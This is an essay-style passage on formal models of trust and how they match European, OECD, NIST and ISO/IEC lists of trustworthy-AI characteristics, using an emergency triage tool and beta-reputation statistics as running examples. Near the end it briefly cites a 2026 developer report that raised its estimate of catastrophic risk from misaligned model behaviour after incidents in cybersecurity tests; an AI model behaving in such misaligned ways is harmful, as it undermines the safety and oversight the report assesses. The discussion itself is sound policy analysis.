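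This willingness is the trustor's, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone's model concerns the trustee's willingness. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares five models of trust, including both of these, and marks willingness as an ingredient only in Castelfranchi's. In Mayer and his co-authors' model, the trustor instead judges the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trustor, and integrity is keeping to ethical principles that the trustor agrees with. Either might make a trustee willing. The colleague may watch the patient because he likes the nurse, or because he thinks people should keep their promises.

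Trust is high when the trustor rates all three highly, and a low rating on any of them can weaken it. We can conclude from this that a supplier with more integrity deserves more trust, other things being equal, but not whether it deserves enough trust to buy from. The model is only partly formal because it names its variables but has no rule for deriving a decision from them. It also has no variable for opportunity. In *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2010) criticise the 1995 definition for a different reason, that it reduces trust to the trustor's willingness.

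Human oversight, the first of the European requirements, fits the 1995 definition awkwardly. A nurse who checks every classification is hardly vulnerable to the tool, so she needs little trust in it. Oversight fits the Italian model more easily, as part of a safe environment, which raises her trust that the patient will be seen and reduces how much she needs to trust the tool.

### Which beliefs the policy lists support

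Policy lists describe characteristics of AI systems, which can relate to the beliefs in the model in two ways. A characteristic may make a belief about the system true, or it may give the trustor evidence for that belief. The table sorts the characteristics on the European, OECD, NIST and ISO/IEC lists on this basis.

| Part of the model | Characteristics that bear on it | What the lists leave open |
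|---|---|---|
| Competence | Validity, accuracy, reliability, robustness, much of fairness | The task and the required success rate |
| Opportunity | Security, human oversight | Conditions where people use the system |
| Disposition | Reliability, robustness | The settings in use |
| Willingness | None directly; accountability comes closest | Whose willingness counts |
| Evidence for the beliefs | Transparency, explainability | How much evidence is enough |
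| The trustor's goal | Privacy, fairness and social well-being each imply one | Who has the goal |
| Dependence | None | Who needs the system, and what they would do without it |
| Threshold and acceptable damage | Safety | The level |

Competence has the most entries, and part of fairness belongs there too. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) discusses algorithms that detect skin cancer about as well as doctors in tests, or better. Some of them perform significantly worse on dark skin. Such a program is less competent for a patient with dark skin, and a model of trust that includes the context would show this. Not all unfairness is a lack of competence, since a triage tool could be equally accurate for everyone and still use a patient's postcode in a way that people find unjust.

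Transparency helps a trustor find out how good a tool is at recognising torn aortas, but does not make the tool any better at it. Finding this out is also harder than it appears from the lists. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a regress. Researchers often explain an opaque program with a second, simpler program that is supposed to represent it. The second program may be biased or leave out something important, so somebody has to check it too, perhaps with a third.

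Durán and Pozzi compare transparency with "computational reliabilism", which justifies belief in a system's outputs without examining its internal workings. It relies on indicators such as technical robustness, agreement with established scientific practice, and whether the results survive debate among experts. However, a diagnostic system counts as reliable even when it misses a patient's cancer, provided that it is right often enough. When only a few indicators are available, they may also carry too much weight.

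People easily overlook disposition because they tend to assume that software does whatever it can do. A triage tool with a high AUC is competent at ranking patients, but its disposition is low if the hospital sets the threshold for urgency so high that the tool misses many torn aortas. The lists' general reliability requirements partly cover this problem, but none of the lists has an entry for settings such as the threshold.

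No characteristic on the four lists describes willingness. ISO/IEC's examples include integrity, which is also the name of the third component of the 1995 model, but in information technology the word normally means that data are complete and that nobody has tampered with them. Accountability comes closer, because a supplier that has to answer for missed patients has a reason to want its tool to work. But this willingness is the supplier's, and a supplier with a reason to be careful may still be careless.

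### Whose goal, and who depends on the system

The lists imply goals but don't specify whose they are. Privacy serves a patient who wants to keep her records confidential, and environmental well-being serves people who may never enter the hospital. The nurse may have neither goal in mind when she decides who should be seen next. ISO/IEC's "stakeholders' expectations" come closest to the trustor's goal, but what people expect can differ from what they want, as when nurses have learned to expect poor warnings but still want their patients seen in time.

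The omission matters because people's goals conflict. *Risk Models of National Identity Systems* (Smart, Pickering and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a military drone, which may be trustworthy to the soldiers who control it but cannot also be trustworthy to the enemy. It is useful to the soldiers partly because it is untrustworthy to the enemy. Smart and colleagues conclude that no system is trustworthy to everyone, so designers should ask whose interests their system is meant to serve. Falcone and Castelfranchi build this into their notation, which always defines a trustee's trustworthiness relative to a particular trustor and task.

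Dependence appears in the EU's AI Act, though not in connection with the word "trustworthy". Under Article 7, the Commission must weigh several criteria before it adds a new use of AI to the high-risk list. One is how far the people a system could harm depend on its output, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out. Another is whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system. A patient in an emergency department meets both descriptions. The Act uses dependence to decide which kinds of system need strict rules, but it plays little part when a provider must show that a particular system complies.

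The Act's criterion also covers only one of the model's two kinds of dependence, the strong dependence of a patient who has no alternative to the tool. The nurse depends on it weakly, because she could do the sorting herself and uses the tool only if it does better. To know whether it does, she needs a comparison with triage by nurses alone, and none of the lists requires one.

### The objection that software has no will

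Some philosophers think that the gap at willingness cannot be filled. Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, and in 2019 he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues reconstruct the argument that he and other critics have in common:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or keeps to moral obligations towards the trustor.
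2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

It makes sense to call a malicious person untrustworthy, but according to the critics, calling a program either trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like giving a colour to a number. They are therefore not concluding that people should distrust AI. Russell Hardin held a similar view before the current debate. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, he wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily.

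In Mark Ryan's version, which Durán and Pozzi set out, AI does not meet the conditions of accounts of trust that require goodwill, or of those that require the trustee to bear responsibility or blame. It can satisfy an account based only on how likely the trustee is to perform, but that account cannot explain Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment, so it cannot distinguish trust from reliance. Ryan concludes that policy writers should replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the term.

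Joanna Bryson worries that if people get used to trusting AI, companies can blame the system for harm that the companies caused. She writes that "AI is not a thing to be trusted" but a set of techniques for making institutions and people more trustworthy. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt fear that if patients come to think of trust as accuracy, they may undervalue what they get from a doctor who cares about them.

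Taken strictly, the objection rules out any match, because *w*, and therefore *D*, would have no value for a triage tool, however many characteristics a policy text listed. But Castelfranchi and Falcone's model does not contain the first premise. They require the trustor to have goals and beliefs, but say the trustee need not. Their 1998 paper, *Principles of trust for MAS*, starts with reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust and works up to forms based on morality and reputation. They split *w* into intention and persistence only for trustees that have intentions. For a tool, *w* is the belief that it will do the task, and a hospital can find evidence for that by testing the tool with the settings it will use.

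Ryan could answer that this is just reliance. He would be right about the triage tool, but the nurse's calculation would be the same whether we called it trust or reliance. The model is less able to explain how people react to failure. If *w* contains no intention, then under the model the nurse has no grounds to feel betrayed when the tool misses a patient. That seems correct if the tool simply failed, but wrong if the supplier knew about the fault and kept quiet.

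### Replies that keep trust in the AI system

Ferrario and colleagues try to separate trust from reliance without appealing to motives. In their account, which Zanotti and colleagues summarise, a physician first relies on a medical AI while revising her opinion of it. She trusts it once she stops gathering information about it and relies on it without monitoring. Trust in this sense doesn't require willingness, but it conflicts with the human oversight on the European list, which requires somebody to keep monitoring the system. In a hospital that complied fully, the nurses responsible for oversight would rely on the tool but never trust it in this sense.

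Zanotti and colleagues doubt that the absence of monitoring is enough to turn reliance into trust, though they admit that this debate soon becomes a clash of intuitions. They start instead from the purpose of the notion of trustworthy AI. Only one of the seven European requirements covers accuracy and resistance to attack. The others cover matters such as fairness and respect for people's autonomy, which the word "reliable" describes poorly. They propose that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. Each requires the trustee to be reliable and also requires something ethical that gives a vulnerable trustor an extra guarantee.

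Zanotti et al. give the example of Jessie, who holds an old ladder while a colleague climbs it. The climber can't be sure that Jessie will pay attention, but Jessie is morally obliged not to let the climber fall on purpose. In AI, they argue, features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight play the role of Jessie's obligation. The program needs no goodwill, so Metzinger's objection no longer applies.

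This reply matches the European guidelines more closely than any other, but mainly because Zanotti and colleagues took their notion from the guidelines, so the match is weak evidence that the guidelines capture trust. Their account also isn't a formal model, since it has no variables or rule, and they say that their set of features is incomplete. The ethical features also don't serve the same function as willingness. Jessie's obligation makes her more likely to hold the ladder, whereas a triage tool's respect for privacy does not make it more likely to warn the nurse.

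A critic could accept all the ethical requirements and still call for "reliable and fair AI" without mentioning trust. Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust applies in situations of risk and vulnerability, which the notion of reliance hardly captures. But the traveller on the rotten bridge is vulnerable and at risk, and she only relies on the bridge. Zanotti and colleagues want to extend trust to AI but not to thermostats and lifts, because AI is more autonomous and its workings are harder to see. These are differences of degree, and they would make an opaque AI system a better candidate for trust than a simple one that a nurse could check by hand.

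Durán and Pozzi use an example to argue that accuracy is not enough. A neural network that predicts from people's faces who is a criminal reportedly reached about 95% accuracy, yet they rightly say that no judge should sentence anyone based on its predictions. Goodwill in the network would not help, because punishing people for their faces is wrong. The task itself is illegitimate, and a policy can rule out a task without using any notion of trust, as the AI Act's prohibitions do.

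An AI system's function can supply the standard that motives supply in people. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI system has obligations that come from its function, roughly as a heart ought to pump blood, and that it is trustworthy if it meets them. Ferrario similarly holds that a system's intended function determines its commitments. Both accounts fit the policy texts fairly well. NIST's notion of validity refers to a specific intended use, and the AI Act requires the provider to state a system's intended purpose. The texts therefore require someone to name a task, and willingness becomes a disposition to carry it out, but they don't specify how strong that disposition has to be. The supplier also has a large influence on what the function is, so a tool sold to shorten queues could meet its obligations even if patients with torn aortas were left waiting.

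Georg Starke and colleagues keep willingness as part of trust but argue for a weak sense of intention that AI systems can satisfy. If they are right, the nurse's formula, including its factor for intention, applies unchanged to the tool. A policy text would then need a way to measure that factor, which none of the four lists provides.

### Trust in the people behind the system

Margit Sutrop argues that trust in AI is trust in the humans who design and develop it. Philip Nickel takes a middle position, in which people can trust an AI system by giving it authority to settle certain questions, but its designers must live up to the resulting expectations. Durán and Pozzi list both views among the ways of making sense of trust in AI. Bryson's remark about institutions supports a similar view, and regulators and assessors, as well as suppliers, can be trustees.

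Willingness has its ordinary meaning for a supplier, who can intend to fix a fault, lose interest, or hide the fault. Accountability is therefore directly relevant to this model of trust, as are the AI Act's duties to document a system and monitor it after sale. The European principles also resemble what the 1995 model calls integrity, but integrity in that model means keeping to principles that the trustor agrees with, while the expert group chose the European principles.

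This reply accounts for the missing willingness better than the others, but it implies that "trustworthy AI" names the wrong trustee. It also splits the match between two trust relations. The nurse trusts the tool for its competence and disposition, and the hospital trusts the supplier for its willingness, so somebody has to connect the two.

In practice, certificates and assessments are supposed to connect them. The hospital trusts an assessor who trusts the supplier, so the hospital trusts the supplier too. Falcone and Castelfranchi show that this inference holds only if the trustor believes the person in the middle is good at evaluating others who do the task, which is a different competence from being good at the task itself. Someone may trust her doctor greatly, and her doctor may trust a certain mechanic, but she has no reason to trust the mechanic unless the doctor is a good judge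 of mechanics. A hospital should therefore ask how well the assessor judges triage tools, since a general reputation for honesty does not establish this.

If the supplier pays a second company to label its training data, the hospital's trust in the supplier does not automatically extend to that company either. The supplier may know how to catch the second company's mistakes, which the hospital could not do alone.

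A judgment about willingness is harder to pass on than one about competence, because willingness depends on the relation between two parties. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that a motive such as money usually transfers, since a business that serves one client for pay will probably serve another. Friendship, gratitude and obedience to a superior may not transfer. A supplier answers an assessor's questions promptly because the assessor can keep the supplier's product off the market. A small hospital that reports a missed patient has no such power, so it can infer little from the assessor's good experience about how the supplier will respond.

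## Trust that a stated contract will be kept

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) base their model of trust on what people expect a system to do and whether it can do it. They leave out the system's willingness because they hold that an AI system has capabilities but no real intent. A hospital that cannot judge how willing a supplier is to help can still write down what it expects of the triage tool and ask whether the tool can do it. They call the expected behaviour a "contract". It need not be a legal document, and users may at first only assume it, but someone has to state it before anyone can usefully discuss whether people trust the system.

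### The definitions

Let H be a person, M an AI system and C a contract, which includes the context of use.

- M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.

For the triage tool, C might require it to class as urgent at least 95% of the adults who arrive at this department with a torn aorta. The tool is trustworthy to C if it can do this, whatever the nurses think of it. The night nurse trusts it to C if she believes it can do this and is willing to be exposed to its mistakes.

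To be vulnerable in this sense, H must see failure as undesirable and possible. A nurse who has already examined a patient and is sure of the answer risks nothing by consulting the tool, so her use of it doesn't involve trust. Jacovi and colleagues therefore object to experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. They sorted the seven datasets of a language benchmark by how much effort the tasks take and how much harm an error could do, and found only two or three suitable for studying trust. An assessor who tests the tool in an office is not vulnerable to it either, and can establish that it is trustworthy without trusting it.

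H distrusts M if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to M. A nurse who has never heard of the tool neither trusts nor distrusts it.

One of their examples shows why the contract has to be explicit. Suppose a triage tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of patients under fifty and 10% of older patients, and the two groups are equally large. A nurse who knows this can sensibly use the tool for the younger patients, even though its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. "Correct" is too vague a contract, and the tool cannot keep it, but it may well be able to keep a contract about patients under fifty.

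### Warranted trust and the attractive interface

In this model, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A person's trust passes this test if and only if it would change when the system's ability to keep the contract changed.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with an attractive interface. A supplier with a large budget can afford both a polished interface and a well-trained model, so good interfaces and good predictions tend to occur together. A nurse might trust the tool because of its interface. If the supplier made the predictions worse but left the interface unchanged, she would trust the tool as much as before, so her trust was unwarranted from the start. If she trusts the tool because of its record of correct predictions, her trust should fall as the predictions get worse. The problem also arises in practice. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which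 an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

The first nurse's trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent. She won't come to harm while it stays excellent, but nothing would warn her if it got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction. It treats warranted trust as mostly appropriate but allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Distrust can be warranted too. If the tool is bad at recognising sick children, a nurse who distrusts it with children for that reason is using it well. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) adopts the definitions and concludes that designers should try to prevent both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust.

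The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure the trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted, but it also depends on how much the researchers altered the system. Even a nurse who trusted the tool because of its interface would lose confidence if it began to class every patient as not urgent. Read literally, the definition requires only that some change in capability would affect her trust, so nearly all trust is warranted. To be useful, it needs to specify the size of the change, such as a fall from 95% to 85% in the share of torn aortas that the tool catches.

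### Trust from reasoning and trust from behaviour

Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. For "intrinsic" trust, the user has to understand the system's true reasoning and find that it matches her prior idea of good reasoning on the task. A nurse may expect a triage tool to give weight to sudden, tearing chest pain and none to the order in which patients arrived. If she can see that it does so, she has a reason to trust it. A layman could follow every step of a small decision tree for the same task and gain no intrinsic trust, because he doesn't know which steps a good one would contain. An explanation that satisfies a transparency requirement may therefore give grounds for trust to a nurse but not to her patient.

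"Extrinsic" trust comes from the system's behaviour, and amounts to trust in whoever or whatever evaluated it. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, data from actual use, or a test set (cases with known answers). Data from actual use are the most realistic, but they often lack confirmed answers, and nobody controls which cases they include. Developers can build a test set around a particular contract, for example by including enough patients of each ethnic group to compare error rates.

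Test data can support trust under three conditions:

1. The data represent the cases that the contract covers, and the recorded answers are right. If a patient with a torn aorta went home undiagnosed, the hospital's records may list "not urgent" as the correct answer.
2. The cases do not change much over time. A test from before a neighbouring hospital closed may not represent the patients who arrive now.
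3. The measure represents the contract, so that a system passes if it can keep the contract and fails if it cannot. The pooled AUC for triage models doesn't meet this condition for a contract about torn aortas, because it covers other illnesses too.

The third condition is especially hard to meet for fairness. Researchers have several formal measures of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups, and no system can satisfy them all, so a developer has to decide which one the contract refers to.

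These conditions also apply to certificates. If a nurse trusts the tool because it passed a conformity assessment, her trust is warranted only if a tool that could not keep the contract would have failed it. Otherwise the certificate gives her no better reason to trust the tool than the attractive interface does.

### The European requirements as contracts

Jacovi and colleagues treat the seven requirements of the EU's 2019 guidelines as a guide to which contracts are worth having. In a table, they split the requirements into 25 narrower items and match each with two things: a type of document in which developers could report on it, and a method of explanation or analysis that could support trust in it. The documents include model cards and factsheets, which are standard forms for describing a model's performance and other properties. These are some of the rows:

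| Item in the EU guidelines | Document | Explanation or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factsheets | Contrast sets, behavioural testing |
| A high level of accuracy | Model cards | None |
| Fallback plan and general safety | None | None |
| Human oversight | None | Explanations in recommender systems |
| Avoiding unfair bias | Fairness checklists | Removing bias by altering the data |
| Impact on society and democracy | Fairness checklists | Explanations for fact-checking or spotting fake news |
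| Redress | Fairness checklists | None |

Five of the 25 items have no document and ten have no method. Three have neither: a fallback plan, accessibility, and making it clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.

Whether an item has an entry in the last column doesn't show whether it can be checked. Accuracy has no entry because the column is mainly about explanation, yet it is among the easiest qualities to measure. Democracy has two entries, a fairness checklist and a tool for explaining fact-checks, but an auditor could not use them to determine whether a system is good for democracy.

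Accuracy has to be specified more precisely before it can serve as a contract. "A high level of accuracy" has no task, group of patients or pass mark, so a tool can neither keep nor break it. Adding a number is not enough, because if one patient in a thousand had a torn aorta, a tool that never detected one would still be right about 99.9% of patients. The contract about adults with a torn aorta avoids this problem by naming the behaviour, the context and the required rate, so a hospital can test whether a tool keeps it.

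Redress, which is part of accountability, does not make a usable contract for the tool. The family of a patient who died waiting should be able to complain and get an answer, and this promise can be made precise, for example by setting a thirty-day limit. But the hospital or the supplier keeps the promise, and no change in the tool's capability would affect it. Jacovi and colleagues class trust in developers as trust between people and leave it out of their model, and their definition of warranted trust does not apply to it.

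The model therefore only partly matches the policy lists. It has no rule for deciding which contracts matter, but the lists supply the subjects. The model shows that each item on the lists still needs a behaviour, a context, a level and a person who is to trust the system before anyone can test it. ISO/IEC's definition is the closest in form, and writing the stakeholders' expectations down as a contract would remove its problem with lowered expectations.

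### Where the idea of a contract comes from

The model descends from Hawley's account, on which trusting someone to do something means believing she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. These commitments may be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and a person can acquire one just by taking on a role. The term "contractual trust" comes from Jonathan Tallant's *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), which uses it for any trust in someone to perform a particular action, such as locking a door. Neither philosopher requires anyone to state the commitment. Jacovi and his co-authors added that requirement, without which an auditor could not test a system against a contract.

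Tallant also corrects Hawley's account of distrust, on which we distrust someone when we recognise their commitment but do not rely on them to keep it. He imagines a shopper who is sure that an online retailer would deliver in time for Christmas but buys from a local shop because she wants to support the shop. She doesn't distrust the retailer. On Tallant's amended version, people distrust another party only if they don't rely on it because they doubt it. Likewise, a hospital that turns down a triage tool because of its price need not distrust the tool.

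It is less clear whether a machine can have commitments. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, consider the suggestion that a machine gets its commitments from its design. They object that a cancer program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours would then be as trustworthy as one that can, since both work as designed. Hawley could answer that anything in the role of a cancer program takes on further commitments, including one to recognise simple tumours. Simion and Kelp reply that these further commitments have no source, because particular products have design plans but cancer programs in general do not. They add that on Hawley's account something can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, so a self-driving car that never agrees to take anyone anywhere would count as trustworthy.

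The example of the car is not a problem for the contract model, because on that model a system is only ever trustworthy to some contract. Bad design is harder to deal with. If a supplier wrote a contract that excluded torn aortas, the tool could keep it perfectly, and so be trustworthy to that contract, without helping a patient who has one. Critics of Simion and Kelp's function-based account raised a similar problem, that a video recommender could fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept that such a system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. On either account, someone still has to decide whether the task is worth doing.

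The party that has the obligation is also not always the party that is trusted. Jacovi and his co-authors like the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, but the trustee in their model is the system. Bryson (2018), in *AI Global Governance No One Should Trust AI*, would place trust in the party that has the obligation. She describes trust as a relation between peers in which one believes the other's promises. People do not need it for AI, she argues, because they can know how likely a system is to perform its task and can hold its makers to account.

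Jacovi and colleagues answer that people treat AI systems as if they had intentions, so "reliance" does not describe their attitude. They therefore define AI as automation to which the user attributes intent. Oddly, this means that two nurses may hold the same beliefs about what the triage tool can do and run the same risk, yet only the one who thinks of it as having intentions trusts it, while the other merely relies on it. A policy text cannot control how nurses think of their software, so the definitions are more useful for policy without this condition, and none of the reasoning about contracts depends on it.

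### People who never made a contract

Most people affected by an AI system have not agreed to anything. Jacovi and his co-authors mention loan applicants, whom a credit-scoring model may wrongly reject, but treat them as trustors only "if they have a choice" about using it. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that the public usually has no such choice and is subject to AI rather than a user of it. People often don't know they have encountered an AI system, and they could not assess so many systems even if they did. The paper directs this argument at a model based on ability, benevolence and integrity, but it applies equally to trust in a contract, because the patient in the waiting room has not read the contract and cannot perceive whether the tool keeps it.

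Hawley's work answers part of the objection. A friend promises your daughter a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine because you are counting on it. You trust the friend to keep a promise she made to someone else. Similarly, a patient could trust the tool to keep a contract between the hospital and the supplier if she knows about it.

In *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Tallant (2022) defends a later view that no longer requires a commitment. You trust someone to do something if you believe that she ought to do it and that she would if called upon. A patient can believe that urgent cases ought to come first without anyone having promised it. This definition covers people who have no contract, but it makes trust harder to check. People disagree about what ought to happen, and an auditor cannot test whether a system does what it ought to until somebody writes that down.

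Tallant also gives the example of Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important dinner and then learns that the company nearly always delivers late. She has no time to change her plans, so she continues to rely on the company and hopes for the best. Hawley's definition implies that she still trusts the company, which seems wrong. A patient in the waiting room who has heard that the tool misses torn aortas, but has nowhere else to go, is in the same position. The contract model correctly treats both as vulnerable but not trusting, because they don't believe that the other side can deliver.

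The objection therefore doesn't refute the definition of trustworthiness, since an assessor can check on the patients' behalf whether the tool keeps its contract. It is a stronger objection to the idea that meeting the contract would produce public trust. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust the wider system of rules and enforcement around AI, and that this trust depends on seeing the system punish those who break the rules. Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, use the contract model's definition of trustworthiness for technical competence alone. They add that the technology must benefit the public and that the institution using it must act with integrity. In the case of predictive policing in Los Angeles, they find that the police department failed the integrity condition in several ways. Such failures could remain even if a program predicted crime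 exactly as its contract states.

### How capable is capable enough

"Capable of maintaining the contract" contains no threshold. If the contract is to class every torn aorta as urgent, and a tool catches 94 in 100, it is unclear whether the tool is capable of keeping it. Simion and Kelp explicitly include a threshold by counting a system as trustworthy if its disposition to meet its obligations is strong enough for the context. How strong that is depends partly on the practical interests of the people making the judgement. This explains why patients and hospital managers might disagree about the same tool, but it does not give an auditor a numerical threshold to apply.

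The simplest repair is to put the number in the contract, as the triage example does with its 95%. Software engineers now do this for AI agents, drawing on contracts between parts of a program rather than on the philosophy of trust. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules, which an agent may never break, from soft rules, which it may break if it recovers. It defines success using a probability *p*, a tolerance *δ* and a recovery window *k*. Suppose an agent has ten soft rules, *p* is 0.99, *δ* is 0.1 and *k* is three turns. With a probability of at least 0.99, the agent must obey all the hard rules throughout the session. With at least the same probability, whenever it is breaking more than one soft rule, it must be back to one or none within three turns.

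Other versions differ in ways that would matter to a regulator. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), an agent fulfils its contract if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5, speed 0.3 and privacy 0.2, and the threshold is 0.7, an agent can pass while failing on privacy entirely, so this rule would not suit a list whose items are all necessary. *ScenicProver* (2025) uses contracts with an assumption and a guarantee, and estimates the probability that a system satisfies them. The system breaks such a contract only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. If a triage contract assumes that staff have entered the patient's blood pressure and they have not, the tool cannot break the contract, whatever happens to the patient. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) includes the grading method in the contract, which can also list referring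 a case to someone else as an acceptable outcome.

These contracts supply the threshold but include no trustor or vulnerability, so they model only trustworthiness. The numbers must also come from outside the mathematics, which doesn't determine whether *p* should be 0.99 or 0.9.

Limits on each system's error rate do not determine how often two systems will fail together. A hospital might have a second AI system check the first, each with a contract to miss at most 5% of urgent patients. If each missed 5% and their errors were independent, both would miss the same patient 0.25% of the time. But Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks through pairs of agents and found that, when both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. At that rate, the two hospital systems would both miss about 4.7% of urgent patients, so the second would catch almost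 none of the patients the first missed.

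## Trust as a probability estimated from evidence

In *Can we trust trust* (1988), the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a probability. When we call someone trustworthy, he wrote, we mean that the probability that they will do something beneficial, or at least not harmful, to us is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of ...". The probability is subjective because it measures how strongly the trustor expects the action, given what she knows. Two nurses with different experience of the triage tool can therefore estimate different probabilities without either being mistaken. How high the probability must be depends on what the trustor stands to gain and lose.

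Gambetta's wording covers both trusting someone and that person being trustworthy, but later probabilistic models separate the two. Nobody knows exactly what share of urgent patients the tool catches, but the nurse has an estimate. The actual share is part of the tool's trustworthiness, and her estimate is part of her trust.

### From past outcomes to an estimate

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) showed how to calculate such an estimate from experience. Jøsang and Ismail had online marketplaces in mind, where a buyer often cannot tell which country's courts would hear a dispute, and suing may cost more than the goods are worth. Buyers therefore need another way to decide whom to deal with, and the obvious one is to look at a seller's past behaviour.

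The model gives each trustee an unknown success rate between 0 and 1. Before there is any evidence, it treats every rate as equally likely. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, a beta distribution describes the trustor's beliefs. This is a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is, and its average is the expected reliability:

*E* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no evidence, *E* is 1/2. After seven good outcomes and one bad one, it is 8/10, below the observed rate of 7/8. The formula works as if the trustor had already seen one success and one failure, so a tool that has been right about its only patient gets 2/3 rather than 1. A hospital with earlier evidence, such as trials of a similar tool, can start from different numbers. The starting point matters less as cases accumulate.

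Combining evidence from several sources means adding their counts. If one hospital has recorded 40 urgent patients caught and 2 missed, and another 49 caught and 7 missed, together they have 89 caught and 9 missed. Jøsang and Ismail require the sources to be independent, so nobody may count the same outcomes twice. A supplier whose two certificates rest on the same test data has only one body of evidence.

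### Two tools with the same score

Suppose tool A has caught 8 of 8 urgent patients, and tool B has caught 89 of 98. If we add one success and one failure to each record, both tools have an expected reliability of 0.9 (9/10 and 90/100). But the hospital has far more evidence about tool B.

Jøsang's "subjective logic" represents this difference by splitting an opinion into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. The beta model supplies the values:

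*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The expected reliability is *b* plus half of *u*. The last two rows of the table come from the beta distributions themselves.

| | Tool A: 8 of 8 | Tool B: 89 of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reliability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Belief | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Disbelief | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Rate that the tool exceeds with 95% probability | 0.72 | 0.85 |
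| Probability that the tool catches more than 95% | 37% | Under 3% |

A hospital that must avoid a bad tool should prefer tool B, but one that needs a rate above 95% should keep testing tool A, because B's rate is almost certainly too low. Someone who knew only Gambetta's single probability could not draw this distinction, because it is 0.9 for both tools.

Developers' statements about risk can also blur the difference between uncertainty and disbelief. In its 2026 report on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the AI company Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Subjective logic separates a rise in uncertainty (*u*), which calls for more testing, from a rise in disbelief (*d*), which calls for repairs, but a one-word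 grade does not show which has occurred.

Jøsang and Ismail also give a rule for second-hand evidence, which is what most hospitals get. The hospital multiplies the assessor's belief and disbelief about the tool by its own belief in the assessor's advice, and the remainder is uncertainty. If the hospital's belief in the assessor is 0.7 and the assessor reports the figures for tool B, the hospital's belief in the tool is 0.7 × 0.89, or about 0.62, its disbelief is about 0.06, and its uncertainty is about 0.31. That is more uncertainty than it would have about tool A after watching eight patients itself. Under this rule, distrust of the assessor increases the hospital's uncertainty about the tool, not its disbelief.

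### How much testing supports a claim

The same reasoning shows how many cases a supplier needs before it can make a claim about rare failures. Suppose the supplier wants to show that its triage tool misses fewer than 1 urgent patient in 1,000. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the tool would catch each urgent patient with probability 0.999, and it would catch *n* independent patients in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a tool this bad or worse must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

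0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The supplier therefore needs 2,995 urgent cases with no misses. The beta model gives 2,994 if it starts by treating all miss rates as equally plausible, because this is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success. For 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the tolerated rate gives approximately the number of cases needed.

| Claim: the tool misses fewer than | Cases without a miss, 95% confidence | Cases without a miss, 99% confidence |
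|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

One miss during the test does not refute the claim of a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but it raises the number of cases needed for 95% confidence to about 4,740. The supplier has to decide before the test how many misses it will allow. If it keeps testing until the results support the claim, the chance of accepting a false claim is no longer limited to 5%.

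These are large numbers for a hospital. In the Californian study of undertriage, 21 emergency departments saw 5,929 patients with the study's three dangerous conditions, or about 280 per department. An average department would have needed more than ten times as many to reach 2,995, and far more still if it counted only torn aortas.

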